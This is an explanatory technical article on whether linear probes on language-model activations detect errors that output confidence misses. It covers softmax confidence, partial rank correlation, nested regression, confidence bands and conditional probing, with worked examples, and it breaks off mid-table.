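# Do linear probes on transformer activations detect errors that output confidence misses?

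## What a probe is, and why it may only repeat the model's confidence

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers use to estimate one property from a neural network's internal state. In a language model, that state consists of activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it goes from the input text to the next word. Here, the property is whether the model is about to make an error. Such a detector would be useful because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. But every language model already provides a warning signal that is easier to obtain, the probability it assigns to its own output.

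Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 95%. A probe on a middle layer flags the answer as a likely error. The capital is Canberra, so the flag is correct and the 95% was misleading. The activations may have contained a sign of the error that never reached the output, but this one case cannot establish that, because of how the model arrives at the 95%.

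### From activations to probabilities

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the stream. A layer's activation is the value of that vector after the layer adds its update.

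After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation by a large matrix. This yields one score $z_i$, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Sydney", 2 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Melbourne", their probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and 0.6%.

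Output confidence is any measure of certainty computed from these probabilities. The usual one is the max softmax probability, the largest of them, which is 0.95 in the example. Output entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 0.23 in the example, against a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three equally likely tokens. Entropy can change while the max softmax probability stays the same. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one token 50% and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, the entropy is about 4.1, but the max softmax probability is still 0.5. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses entropy as one of its baselines for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported output). It averages the entropy over the answer and divides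 it by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Per-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the reference text continues with "Canberra", the loss is $-\ln 0.047 \approx 3.05$; if it continues with "Sydney", the loss is about 0.05. Computing the loss requires the true continuation, which a monitor doesn't have, so the monitor must try to predict the loss. Confidence already narrows the possible values considerably. When the top token has probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ if that token was right and at least $-\ln(1-p)$ if it was wrong. At 95% confidence, the loss is therefore either about 0.05 or at least about 3. A further signal is useful if it helps predict whether the top token is right.

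### What a linear probe computes

Alain and Bengio introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), comparing probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The probe is trained while the network stays frozen. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activation values plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$. Given an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.5, 1, −2) and a constant of 0.2, the score is −0.8, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 31%. To build an error detector, researchers collect activations from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the weights to the labels.

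Real activations are much longer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) works with vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, and its trained probe still needs only one dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond. The paper also gives the usual reason for keeping probes linear, which is that a probe with several layers can compute the target itself, making it hard to distinguish what the activations contain from what the probe computes.

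Researchers often score such probes with two statistics. The first, rank correlation, compares only the order of values in two lists. If four tokens have probe scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and losses of 0.1, 0.3, 2 and 9, the rank correlation is 1 because both lists rise together. Swapping two neighbouring losses would lower it to 0.8.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when each answer is labeled right or wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute when errors are rare, because if a model errs 2% of the time, a detector that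 never flags anything is 98% accurate.

### The redundancy problem

The model computes its output probabilities only from its activations. At the last layer the link is almost direct, because each logit is a weighted sum of the final activation's entries (after a rescaling step), which is the same calculation a linear probe performs. Middle layers are further from the output, but each layer adds its update to a running vector, so partial results carry forward. Alain and Bengio showed this in ResNet-50, an image classifier with the same additive design. The error of probes that predicted the image's class fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A middle layer can therefore hold approximate versions of both the prediction and the model's confidence in it.

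When a probe is trained on right and wrong answers, weights that reconstruct the model's confidence will score well, because errors are more common where confidence is low. Nothing in the training procedure favours a different solution. The resulting probe has a respectable AUROC, but anyone who can see the output probabilities could get the same information without labels, training or access to the model's internals. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, calls much of what raw probes pick up "output confidence in disguise", and found that correcting for confidence removes more than half of the raw signal on average.

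A probe that merely tracks confidence can still flag an answer given at 95% if 95% is low for that model on that kind of question. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how image and text classifiers distribute their confidence over right and wrong answers. On handwritten digits, the wrong answers had an average probability of 86%, but the right answers had higher probabilities still. Max softmax probability therefore separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.97, even though its values were misleading as probabilities. In the Sydney case, a monitor that flags every answer below 96% would also have caught the error. A probe can also catch confident errors by chance, since one that flags a fifth of all outputs at random will catch about a fifth of the confident errors.

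None of this proves that probes must be redundant. Alain and Bengio point to the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that later stages of a computation cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. In a transformer, this holds for the activations at all positions taken together, although a single position can still gain information from its neighbours. A layer's activations therefore hold at least as much information about the input as the output does, and presumably a good deal more. The theorem does not establish whether the extra information has anything to do with errors, or whether a weighted sum can extract it.

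A probe might detect errors that output confidence misses, because a next-token probability measures how likely a token is given the words already written, not whether the sentence is true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". The opening is plausible, since Pluto was once the smallest planet, but it is hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. Each token in a sentence can be likely given the ones before it even when the sentence as a whole is false. If the activations also carry information that the statement is going wrong, a probe could detect an error that the next-token probabilities do not show.

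### Three claims that look alike

Research on probes for error detection tends to treat three claims as one: that activations predict errors, that they predict errors better than confidence does, and that they improve the prediction when confidence is already known.

The claim that activations predict errors is the easiest to show and the least informative. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, trains a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on every layer and scores them by AUROC on held-out data. A probe could score high on such a test even if it only reconstructs the model's confidence.

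Comparing how many errors a probe and output confidence each catch can also mislead, because the probe that catches fewer may still find errors that confidence misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each monitor flags 200 answers. An alarm on low confidence catches 60 errors. One probe catches 55, all of them among those 60, so it adds nothing. A second probe catches only 40, but the alarm missed 20 of these, so this is the only probe worth adding to the alarm. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about grammar. A representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word itself leaves them ambiguous will predict them less accurately than a plain list of words, because such ambiguity is rare, but it contains the information that the list lacks. The paper proposes comparing a probe on the baseline alone, such as the word list,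 with a probe on the baseline and representation together.

A probe that beats max softmax probability adds some information to that measure, but it may still be repeating other information in the output, such as the entropy or the wording of the answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore combined token scores, agreement between repeated answers, the text of the answer and the prompt into a baseline, and then added activations. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Activations alone did better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions, even though they added less to the baseline there. This is largely because the recall baseline had little room to improve. For one of the two models, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC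 of 0.98. The baseline also contains far more than confidence, so a small gain over it does not rule out a larger gain over confidence.

Adding activations to a detector can even lower its score. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector built on the paper's own external features scored between 0.770 and 0.833, but between 0.748 and 0.793 when 16,384 activation values were added. More inputs cannot make the best possible predictor worse, so a drop like this suggests that so many noisy inputs are hard to fit. It does not show that the activations contain no useful information.

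Whether a probe detects errors that output confidence misses depends on what the probe adds to confidence. We can't determine this just from the probe having a high AUROC on its own, or from it scoring lower than confidence.

### Early work on predicting errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed max softmax probability as the baseline that any new error detector should beat. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as "nontrivial to surpass", at least for the related task of recognising inputs unlike the training data.

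*Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of error detection with linear probes. The researchers put probes on the layers of an image classifier and trained a second model to predict from the probes' outputs whether the classifier was right. With clean training data, both the probes and max softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong ones, max softmax probability fell to 0.74 and the probes to 0.88. A model trained on the classifier's output probabilities alone got 0.80, so part of the probes' lead came from better use of the output. One of the probes read that same output, so the remaining 0.08 is a fair estimate of what the inner layers added when labels were wrong, compared with nothing on clean data.

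Researchers who used probes to study grammar had a different worry, that a probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. They defined selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real labels, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence about the network.

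Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports selectivity as a difference in AUROC, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But high selectivity does not show that a probe detects errors that confidence misses. A probe that only reproduces the model's confidence will succeed on the real labels, because confidence predicts errors, and fail on shuffled labels, because confidence is unrelated to them. It will therefore have high selectivity even though it adds no information beyond confidence.

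Azaria and Mitchell used a small nonlinear network, not a linear probe, to classify statements as true or false from a large language model's hidden states. They trained it on sentences from five topics and tested it on a sixth, where its accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for another. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), later researchers moved to linear classifiers, and one group concluded that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

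Azaria and Mitchell checked whether the weaker of their two models gave a sentence more probability after "It is true that" or after "It is false that". This method was 56% accurate, against 71% for the classifier. They also compared the classifier's scores with raw sentence probabilities for fewer than twenty sentences, and showed that the probabilities varied with sentence length and the presence of rare words. Both comparisons address whether activations do *better* than one form of confidence. Azaria and Mitchell considered giving the classifier the word probabilities along with the activations, but left this to future work and remarked that the extra information "may be redundant".

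## How to remove confidence from the comparison

For an error probe, partial correlation measures how closely the probe's score and the per-token loss vary together after subtracting what each shares with output confidence. A probe that only repeats confidence should have a partial correlation near zero, even if its raw correlation with the loss is high.

### The formula for one control

Let $s$ be the probe score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the confidence, and write $r_{s\ell}$ for the correlation between score and loss, and so on for the other pairs. The partial correlation of score and loss, controlling for confidence, is

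$$r_{s\ell\cdot c} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sc}\,r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{sc}\,r_{\ell c}$ is the correlation that score and loss would have if confidence were the only link between them. The formula subtracts this product from the actual correlation, then rescales the result because score and loss both vary less once the part explained by confidence is removed.

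For example, Carmichael found a raw correlation of 0.514 for the smallest version of GPT-2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that confidence has a correlation of −0.52 with the probe score and −0.62 with the loss. Both are negative because low confidence goes with high scores and high losses. Their product is 0.322 and the denominator is 0.670, so the partial correlation is (0.514 − 0.322) / 0.670, or about 0.29. If the raw correlation had been 0.32, which may look promising on its own, the partial correlation would have been about zero because confidence would account for all of it.

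The raw correlation alone doesn't determine how much remains after removing confidence. If the probe's correlation with confidence had been stronger, at −0.70, the same 0.514 would have fallen to 0.14, while at −0.20 it would have stayed at 0.51.

### Several controls at once

With several controls, it is easier to reach the partial correlation through regression. Researchers usually apply the method to ranks, so that a few tokens with enormous losses don't dominate the result. The procedure is to rank every variable, use the ranked controls to predict the ranked score and the ranked loss, and correlate what the predictions leave over. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives this as a matrix formula, which in the present notation is

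$$\rho(s,\ell \mid Z) = r\{(I-P_Z)\tilde{s},\ (I-P_Z)\tilde{\ell}\}, \qquad P_Z = \tilde{Z}(\tilde{Z}^{\top}\tilde{Z})^{-1}\tilde{Z}^{\top}$$

The tildes stand for ranks. The matrix $\tilde{Z}$ has one column for each control and a column of ones for the constant. Multiplying a list of ranks by $P_Z$ gives its best linear prediction from the controls, and multiplying it by $I-P_Z$ gives the residuals. The symbol $r$ is the ordinary correlation.

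Suppose five invented tokens have confidence ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, probe score ranks of 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1, and loss ranks of 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2. The raw rank correlation between score and loss is 0.6. A regression on the confidence ranks predicts score ranks of 4.8, 3.9, 3, 2.1 and 1.2, which leaves remainders of 0.2, −0.9, 1, −0.1 and −0.2. The same regression for the loss ranks leaves remainders of −0.6, 1.2, 0, −1.2 and 0.6. The correlation between the two sets of remainders is −0.46, so after removing confidence, higher probe scores tend to go with lower losses, the opposite of the raw result. Five tokens are far too few to support a conclusion, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

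Ranking the values before the regression and ranking the residuals afterwards can give different results when the relationship with the control variable is curved. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a genetics paper, reports that scripts in an earlier version of its analysis ran the regression on the raw values and then ranked the residuals. Because the relationship was curved in that data, the later version ranks the values first.

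The analysis also has to include all the controls at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* tested whether pairs of language models that write differently are less likely to give the same wrong answers. The correlation was −0.037 after controlling only for the gap in ability between the two models, and −0.148 after also controlling for their average ability.

### Why confidence and loss move together

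Confidence and loss are correlated partly because of arithmetic. If the top token has probability $m$, the loss is $-\ln m$ when that token is correct and at least $-\ln(1-m)$ when it is not, because no other token can have a probability above $1-m$. At $m = 0.9$, the loss is either 0.105 or at least 2.30.

No token has a higher probability than the top token's, $m$, so the loss is always at least $-\ln m$. This minimum rises as confidence falls. At $m = 0.2$, the loss is at least 1.61 whichever token comes next. The correlation between confidence and loss will be clearly negative for any reasonably calibrated model (one whose probabilities roughly match how often it is right), though it could be positive for a model that was usually wrong when confident.

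For every token that the model predicted correctly, the loss is $-\ln m$, so the rank correlation between confidence and loss among these tokens is −1. A probe that reconstructs $m$ would rank them perfectly by loss, even though they contain no errors to detect. A probe can therefore score well on raw correlation with loss here just by recovering confidence. Scoring it against a right-or-wrong label avoids this problem, because the label is the same for all of these tokens.

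### What a perfect forecaster leaves for a probe

Suppose that a model's probabilities are exactly right, so that in every context token $i$ comes next with the probability $p_i$ that the model gives it. The loss then equals $-\ln p_i$ with probability $p_i$. The output distribution alone determines which losses are possible and how likely each one is. Two contexts with the same output distribution have the same distribution of losses, no matter how much their activations differ. The expected loss is

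$$E[\ell] = \sum_i p_i\,(-\ln p_i) = H(p)$$

which is the output entropy. Once we know the full output distribution, no probe of any kind can improve the forecast.

A probe can still improve on the max softmax probability, which is only one number from the output distribution. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6 in two contexts. In the first, a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67. In the second, 40 alternatives have 0.01 each, and the entropy is 2.15. When the top token is wrong, the loss is 0.92 in the first context and 4.61 in the second. A probe that reads only the entropy will therefore predict loss among tokens with identical max softmax probability. If half the tokens come from each kind of context, its rank correlation with loss is about 0.16. The probe passes the test even though the model's probabilities are exactly right and the output already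 contains all the information the probe uses.

Such a probe also cannot help find errors, because the top token is wrong 40% of the time in both contexts. For a perfect forecaster, the chance that the top token is wrong is always $1-m$, so max softmax probability is a complete control when the probe predicts whether the top token is right, but not when it predicts loss. If max softmax probability is the only control for confidence, a positive result on loss could come entirely from the shape of the output distribution.

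Adding entropy as a control removes much of this problem, and when Carmichael did so, the correlation for GPT-2 dropped further. Some of it can remain because entropy gives the expected loss, while a rank correlation depends on the expected *rank* of the loss. Two distributions with the same top probability and entropy can have different expected ranks.

Real models are not perfect forecasters. If the true probabilities are $q_i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i q_i(-\ln p_i)$, which differs from the entropy by

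$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)(-\ln p_i)$$

To predict expected loss better than the full output distribution does, a probe has to predict this difference, which means detecting contexts where the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

A probe can detect errors that output confidence misses even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.6 and one alternative 0.4 in two equally common kinds of context. The top token is right 90% of the time in the first kind and 30% in the second. It is right 60% of the time overall, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. The output is the same in both kinds, but the expected loss is 0.55 in the first and 0.79 in the second. A probe that can tell the two kinds apart detects errors that no measure of output confidence could. Probes could therefore still help in question answering, where *Distinguishing the Knowable from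 the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calls language models "remarkably well-calibrated".

Their paper is about one way such a mixture could arise. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed, so a model's uncertainty there comes from missing knowledge and is called epistemic. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a model with complete information about Swedish lakes would have to spread its probability among them. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it is the only kind a perfect forecaster has. In a real model, both kinds can produce the same output probabilities, so a probe that separated them would add information.

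### Where the control falls short

Ideally, a partial correlation of zero would mean that the probe adds nothing to the controls, and a positive one would mean that it adds something. *Semiparametric Efficiency of Residual Correlation Testing under Gaussian Additive Noise Models* (2026) notes that partial correlation characterises conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Confidence and loss are not jointly Gaussian, even after ranking.

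#### Curved relationships

The regression removes only the part of the relationship that is linear in the ranks. Suppose we sort tokens into fifths from least to most confident, and the average loss percentiles are 95, 65, 40, 28 and 22. The best straight line through these leaves residuals of 8.4, −3.3, −10, −3.7 and 8.6. If the probe's average scores follow the same curve, they will have the same residuals, so the two sets will be correlated even if the probe can't distinguish between tokens with the same confidence.

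*A note on the distribution of the partial correlation coefficient* (2011) warns that a test based on linear fits "can break down entirely" when a true relationship is nonlinear. Ranking the variables straightens any relationship in which one is a fixed increasing function of the other, but it can also bend a relationship that was straight. The choice of control can change a result considerably. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity*, the estimated correlation was −0.026 with a linear control for ability on the raw scale, −0.110 with a quadratic control and −0.143 with a rank control.

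Plotting the residuals against each control can reveal a curved relationship that a linear term misses. *Probability-Scale Residuals in HIV/AIDS Research* (Shepherd, Liu and colleagues, 2018) does this for a model that predicts the severity of cervical lesions from age and immune-cell count. With age as a linear term, the model predicted lesions that were too severe for both the youngest and the oldest women. Adding the square of age removed the pattern. Anyone testing a probe could similarly add squared confidence, or a flexible curve for confidence, and check whether the partial correlation remains.

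A more thorough remedy replaces the ranks with a quantity that already accounts for confidence. *Covariate-adjusted Spearman's rank correlation with probability-scale residuals* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that the traditional partial rank correlation "does not have a sensible population parameter", meaning that it is unclear what a sample's value estimates. The paper's alternative compares each value with the distribution that a fitted model predicts for it. If a token has a confidence of 0.9 and its loss is higher than 95% of the losses expected at that confidence, its residual is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The test then correlates the probe score's residuals with the loss's residuals. The resulting correlation is more clearly defined, but it still depends on a model that fits the data well.

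Partial rank correlation can also miss an informative probe score. If the score is high for both unusually low and unusually high losses, the correlation may be zero. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) therefore treats a positive rank test as sufficient, but checks a negative one with partial distance correlation, which can detect relationships of any shape.

#### Imperfect controls

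Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which reflected the temperature only roughly, the correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and, when controlling for the ratings, found a spurious link 92% of the time.

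Max softmax probability has no measurement error, since the model computes it exactly, but it captures only part of the information the output contains about the loss. The test is meant to remove all of that information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full output information has a correlation of 0.7 with both the probe score and the loss, and that the probe score carries no other information about the loss. The raw correlation between probe score and loss is then 0.49, and the partial correlation should be zero after controlling for the output. But a control that has a correlation of 0.8 with the full output information leaves a partial correlation of 0.26, and even one with a correlation of 0.95 leaves 0.09.

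More data makes this problem worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly find that a predictor adds information. In one of their scenarios, with a sample of 30 and strong correlations, this happened 12% of the time. With a sample of 30,000 it happened 76% of the time, even though the underlying correlations were much weaker, because a large sample makes even a small leftover correlation statistically significant. More precise measurement lowered the 76% to 25%, still five times the intended rate. Tests on next-token loss have one data point for every token of text, so statistical significance is almost no evidence that a probe adds information. The size of the effect and whether it shrinks as the controls improve both matter.

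This is a reason to use a stronger control, such as Carmichael's, a small network trained to predict loss from the final layer. But if the network learns the task badly, it is another rough measure, and what it fails to learn can be mistaken for a contribution from the probe.

#### Ratios of correlations

The overlap between the probe and confidence can be measured by how much variance each explains. In the GPT-2 example above, the probe alone explains 26% of the variance in the loss ranks ($0.514^2$), confidence alone explains 38%, and the two together explain 43%. The probe therefore adds 5 percentage points to confidence, which is about a fifth of what it explains by itself, so confidence accounts for about four fifths of the probe's signal. Dividing the partial correlation by the raw one gives a misleadingly low figure for confidence, because 0.29 is 56% of 0.514, which would leave confidence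 accounting for only 44%.

Those 5 points are the squared semipartial correlation. *Built structures influence patterns of energy demand and CO2 emissions across countries* describes this measure in its methods as the share of variance that one predictor explains uniquely, or the gain in $R^2$ from adding it. The squared partial correlation is larger, about 8%, because it divides the same gain by the variance that confidence leaves unexplained.

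The ratio of partial to raw correlation can exceed 100%. If a probe has a correlation of 0.30 with loss and none with confidence, its partial correlation is 0.38. Controlling for confidence removes variation in the loss that the probe could not explain, so the remaining variation correlates more strongly with the probe. Carmichael's claim that confidence removes more than half of the raw signal on average is based on this ratio. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how much of the probe's information is redundant.

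#### Added information and cause

The model computes confidence from its activations, so confidence comes after the signal the probe reads. In medicine or economics, researchers usually control for a variable because it might influence both of the things they are comparing, as the weather affects both ice cream sales and drownings. Here, a middle layer might encode that an answer is doubtful, and later layers might lower the output probability as a result. The probe would then be reading the cause of the lower confidence, and controlling for confidence would remove that signal because the model had used it well.

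A partial correlation near zero means that this probe adds little for someone who already has the output probabilities, though the activations may still contain information about errors. A positive partial correlation does not show that the model detects its own errors but fails to use that information, because a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's computation.

*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, a paper on brain imaging, argues that whether a variable counts as a confound depends on the research question and cannot be determined from the data. Confidence should be controlled for when evaluating a monitor that has access to output probabilities, but in a study of how the model represents doubt, controlling for it could remove what is being studied. The paper also warns that controlling for many variables at once may remove the signal of interest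 entirely.

### Other tests of added information

Partial rank correlation works well for a continuous target such as loss, and it gives a single number that researchers can compare across models. Other tests are often better when answers are either right or wrong, or when the relationship with confidence is complicated.

#### Nested logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an error, which is the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. To test a probe, we fit one model with confidence alone and another that adds the probe score:

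$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = a + b\,c + d\,s$$

The smaller model is the same equation with $d = 0$. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two fits. If the probe adds nothing, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 100 of them are wrong. A probe flags 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate is 20% among the flagged answers and 7.5% among the rest. The log-likelihood is −325.1 without the probe and −313.2 with it. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 23.8, which is strong evidence that the probe provides information about errors that confidence does not.

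The form in which confidence enters the regression matters. For a calibrated model with confidence $m$, the log-odds of an error are $\ln((1-m)/m)$, which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, −2.2 at 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.99. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore about as large in log-odds as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, but a regression on the raw probability treats it as less than a quarter of the size. The regression will then fit poorly among the most confident answers, and the probe may seem to add information when it is only correcting that poor fit. Using the log-odds of confidence avoids this for a calibrated model. For an uncalibrated model, a flexible curve will work, and the likelihood-ratio test can show whether the curve is needed. Shepherd and colleagues used the test this way to confirm that a model of a blood marker fitted better with curved terms.

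The test assumes that the observations are independent and that the probe had no access to their labels. Researchers therefore have to train the probe on one set of answers and run the regressions on another. Tokens from one document are not independent, so the usual threshold of 3.84 is too lenient. A common solution is to resample whole documents with replacement and repeat the entire calculation each time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* compares 703 pairs of models, and each of its 38 models appears in many pairs, so it likewise resamples models and recomputes the full partial correlation, including the controls.

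#### Gain in AUROC

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the strength of the evidence, so it grows with the sample size even if the probe gets no better. A gain in AUROC measures how much better the combined predictor ranks errors above non-errors. In the 1,000-answer example, confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for every answer, and adding the probe's flag raises the AUROC to 0.61. Ten times as many answers with the same error rates would multiply the likelihood-ratio statistic by ten and leave the AUROC unchanged.

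AUROC is the better choice for deciding whether a probe is worth using, but it averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor uses only one. A probe that ranks a few confident errors near the top can be valuable yet barely change the AUROC. The increase in AUROC also tends to be small if confidence already ranks the errors well.

#### Comparison within confidence bands

We can also compare only tokens with nearly the same confidence. We sort the tokens into narrow confidence bands, measure how well the probe predicts errors in each band, and average the results. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (2024) formalizes this idea by averaging the rank correlations among observations with the same values of the control variables. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the relationship between confidence and loss. The results for individual bands can also show that a probe works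 only at certain levels of confidence, which a single partial correlation would hide. The top band shows how well the probe predicts confident errors.

Ahdritz and colleagues used bands to study the two kinds of uncertainty. They tried to predict from a small model's activations whether a much larger model would be confident about the next token. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could have done well just by reading the small model's entropy. The researchers therefore trained and tested separate probes on tokens for which that entropy fell in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token, since entropy is often high after some tokens, such as full stops.

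With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, the best threshold on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 within the band, close to guessing, while a linear probe had 0.94. With LLaMA 65B as the large model, the threshold had 0.54 and the probe 0.93. A probe trained on Wikipedia still reached 0.82 on computer code with the 30B model, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia.

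This is good evidence that activations contain information about uncertainty that entropy does not. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the label was the larger model's confidence, not whether the small model was wrong. The small model was also already unsure about these tokens, so none of them were confident errors. The researchers left out cases near the boundary between the two classes, and restoring them lowered accuracy with the 65B model from 85% to about 75%. Tokens with the same entropy can also have differently shaped output distributions, so some of the 0.94 might still reflect information in the output. As a partial check, the researchers retrained the small model's final output layer to imitate the large model and applied the entropy threshold again. The AUROC rose only to 0.63 for the 30B model and 0.66 for the 65B model.

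Confidence still varies within a band, which matters most at high confidence. For a calibrated model, a band from 0.90 to 0.99 contains tokens with error rates from 10% down to 1%, so a probe that only tracks confidence would still do well inside it. Adding controls also multiplies the number of groups. Ten bands for each of three controls make 1,000 groups, many of which will contain hardly any errors. The method works best with one or two controls and a lot of data.

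#### Conditional probing

All of these tests can start from a finished probe trained without access to confidence, but this can underestimate how much information about errors the activations add beyond confidence. A probe trained on plain error labels will rely heavily on its own estimate of confidence, which is never exact. Controlling for the true confidence removes most of that estimate from the probe's score but leaves its inaccuracies, which may hide a smaller signal that confidence doesn't contain.

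Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, avoids this by giving the baseline to the probe from the start. If $B$ is the baseline (here, confidence) and $\phi$ the activation, the result is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

Perf measures performance on held-out data, and the zeros take the place of the missing activation values. Because the probe already receives confidence as an input, its weights on the activations can capture information that confidence lacks.

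The paper's results for ELMo, an early language model, show how conditional probing differs from subtracting one score from another. With word identity as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the decline measured by subtraction therefore came from the loss of information that the baseline already supplied.

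Hewitt and colleagues call what they measure *usable* information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a linear conditional probe measures what a weighted sum can extract from the activations, and a more complex probe might find more. For error labels, this information is measured in bits per answer. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the flag supplies about 0.017 of the 0.47 bits per answer needed to remove all uncertainty about which answers are wrong. The 0.017 figure is the likelihood-ratio statistic divided by twice the number of answers and converted from natural logarithms to bits.

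Conditional probing is harder to fit because the probe takes thousands of activation values as input alongside the one confidence value. With few labeled errors, this larger probe may do worse on new data than confidence alone, as happened with the hallucination detector whose score dropped when its developers added 16,384 activation values. A negative result can therefore mean that there were too few examples. Conditional probing is most informative when labels are plentiful and the question is what the activations contain. If labels are scarce, or the question is whether a particular finished probe is worth using, nested regression on that probe's score is more reliable because it estimates only one additional number.

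## Running the test on next-token errors

Conditional probing gives the probe the true confidence as an input, so the probe does not have to reconstruct it. Carmichael instead removes confidence from the labels before training, so reconstructing it helps the probe much less.

### From loss to label to score

The procedure starts by running the frozen model over ordinary text. For every token it records the loss $\ell$, the max softmax probability $m$ and the activation norm $\lVert h\rVert$, which is the length of the activation vector at the layer under test. A least-squares regression then predicts the loss from the other two:

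$$\hat{\ell} = a + b\,m + c\,\lVert h\rVert$$

The prediction $\hat{\ell}$ is roughly the loss one would expect for a token with that confidence and norm. A token gets the label 1 if its actual loss is higher than $\hat{\ell}$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, ignoring the norm, that the regression gives $\hat{\ell} = 5 - 5m$. Four invented tokens would then get these labels:

| Max softmax probability | Expected loss | Probability of the token that came next | Actual loss | Label |
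|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
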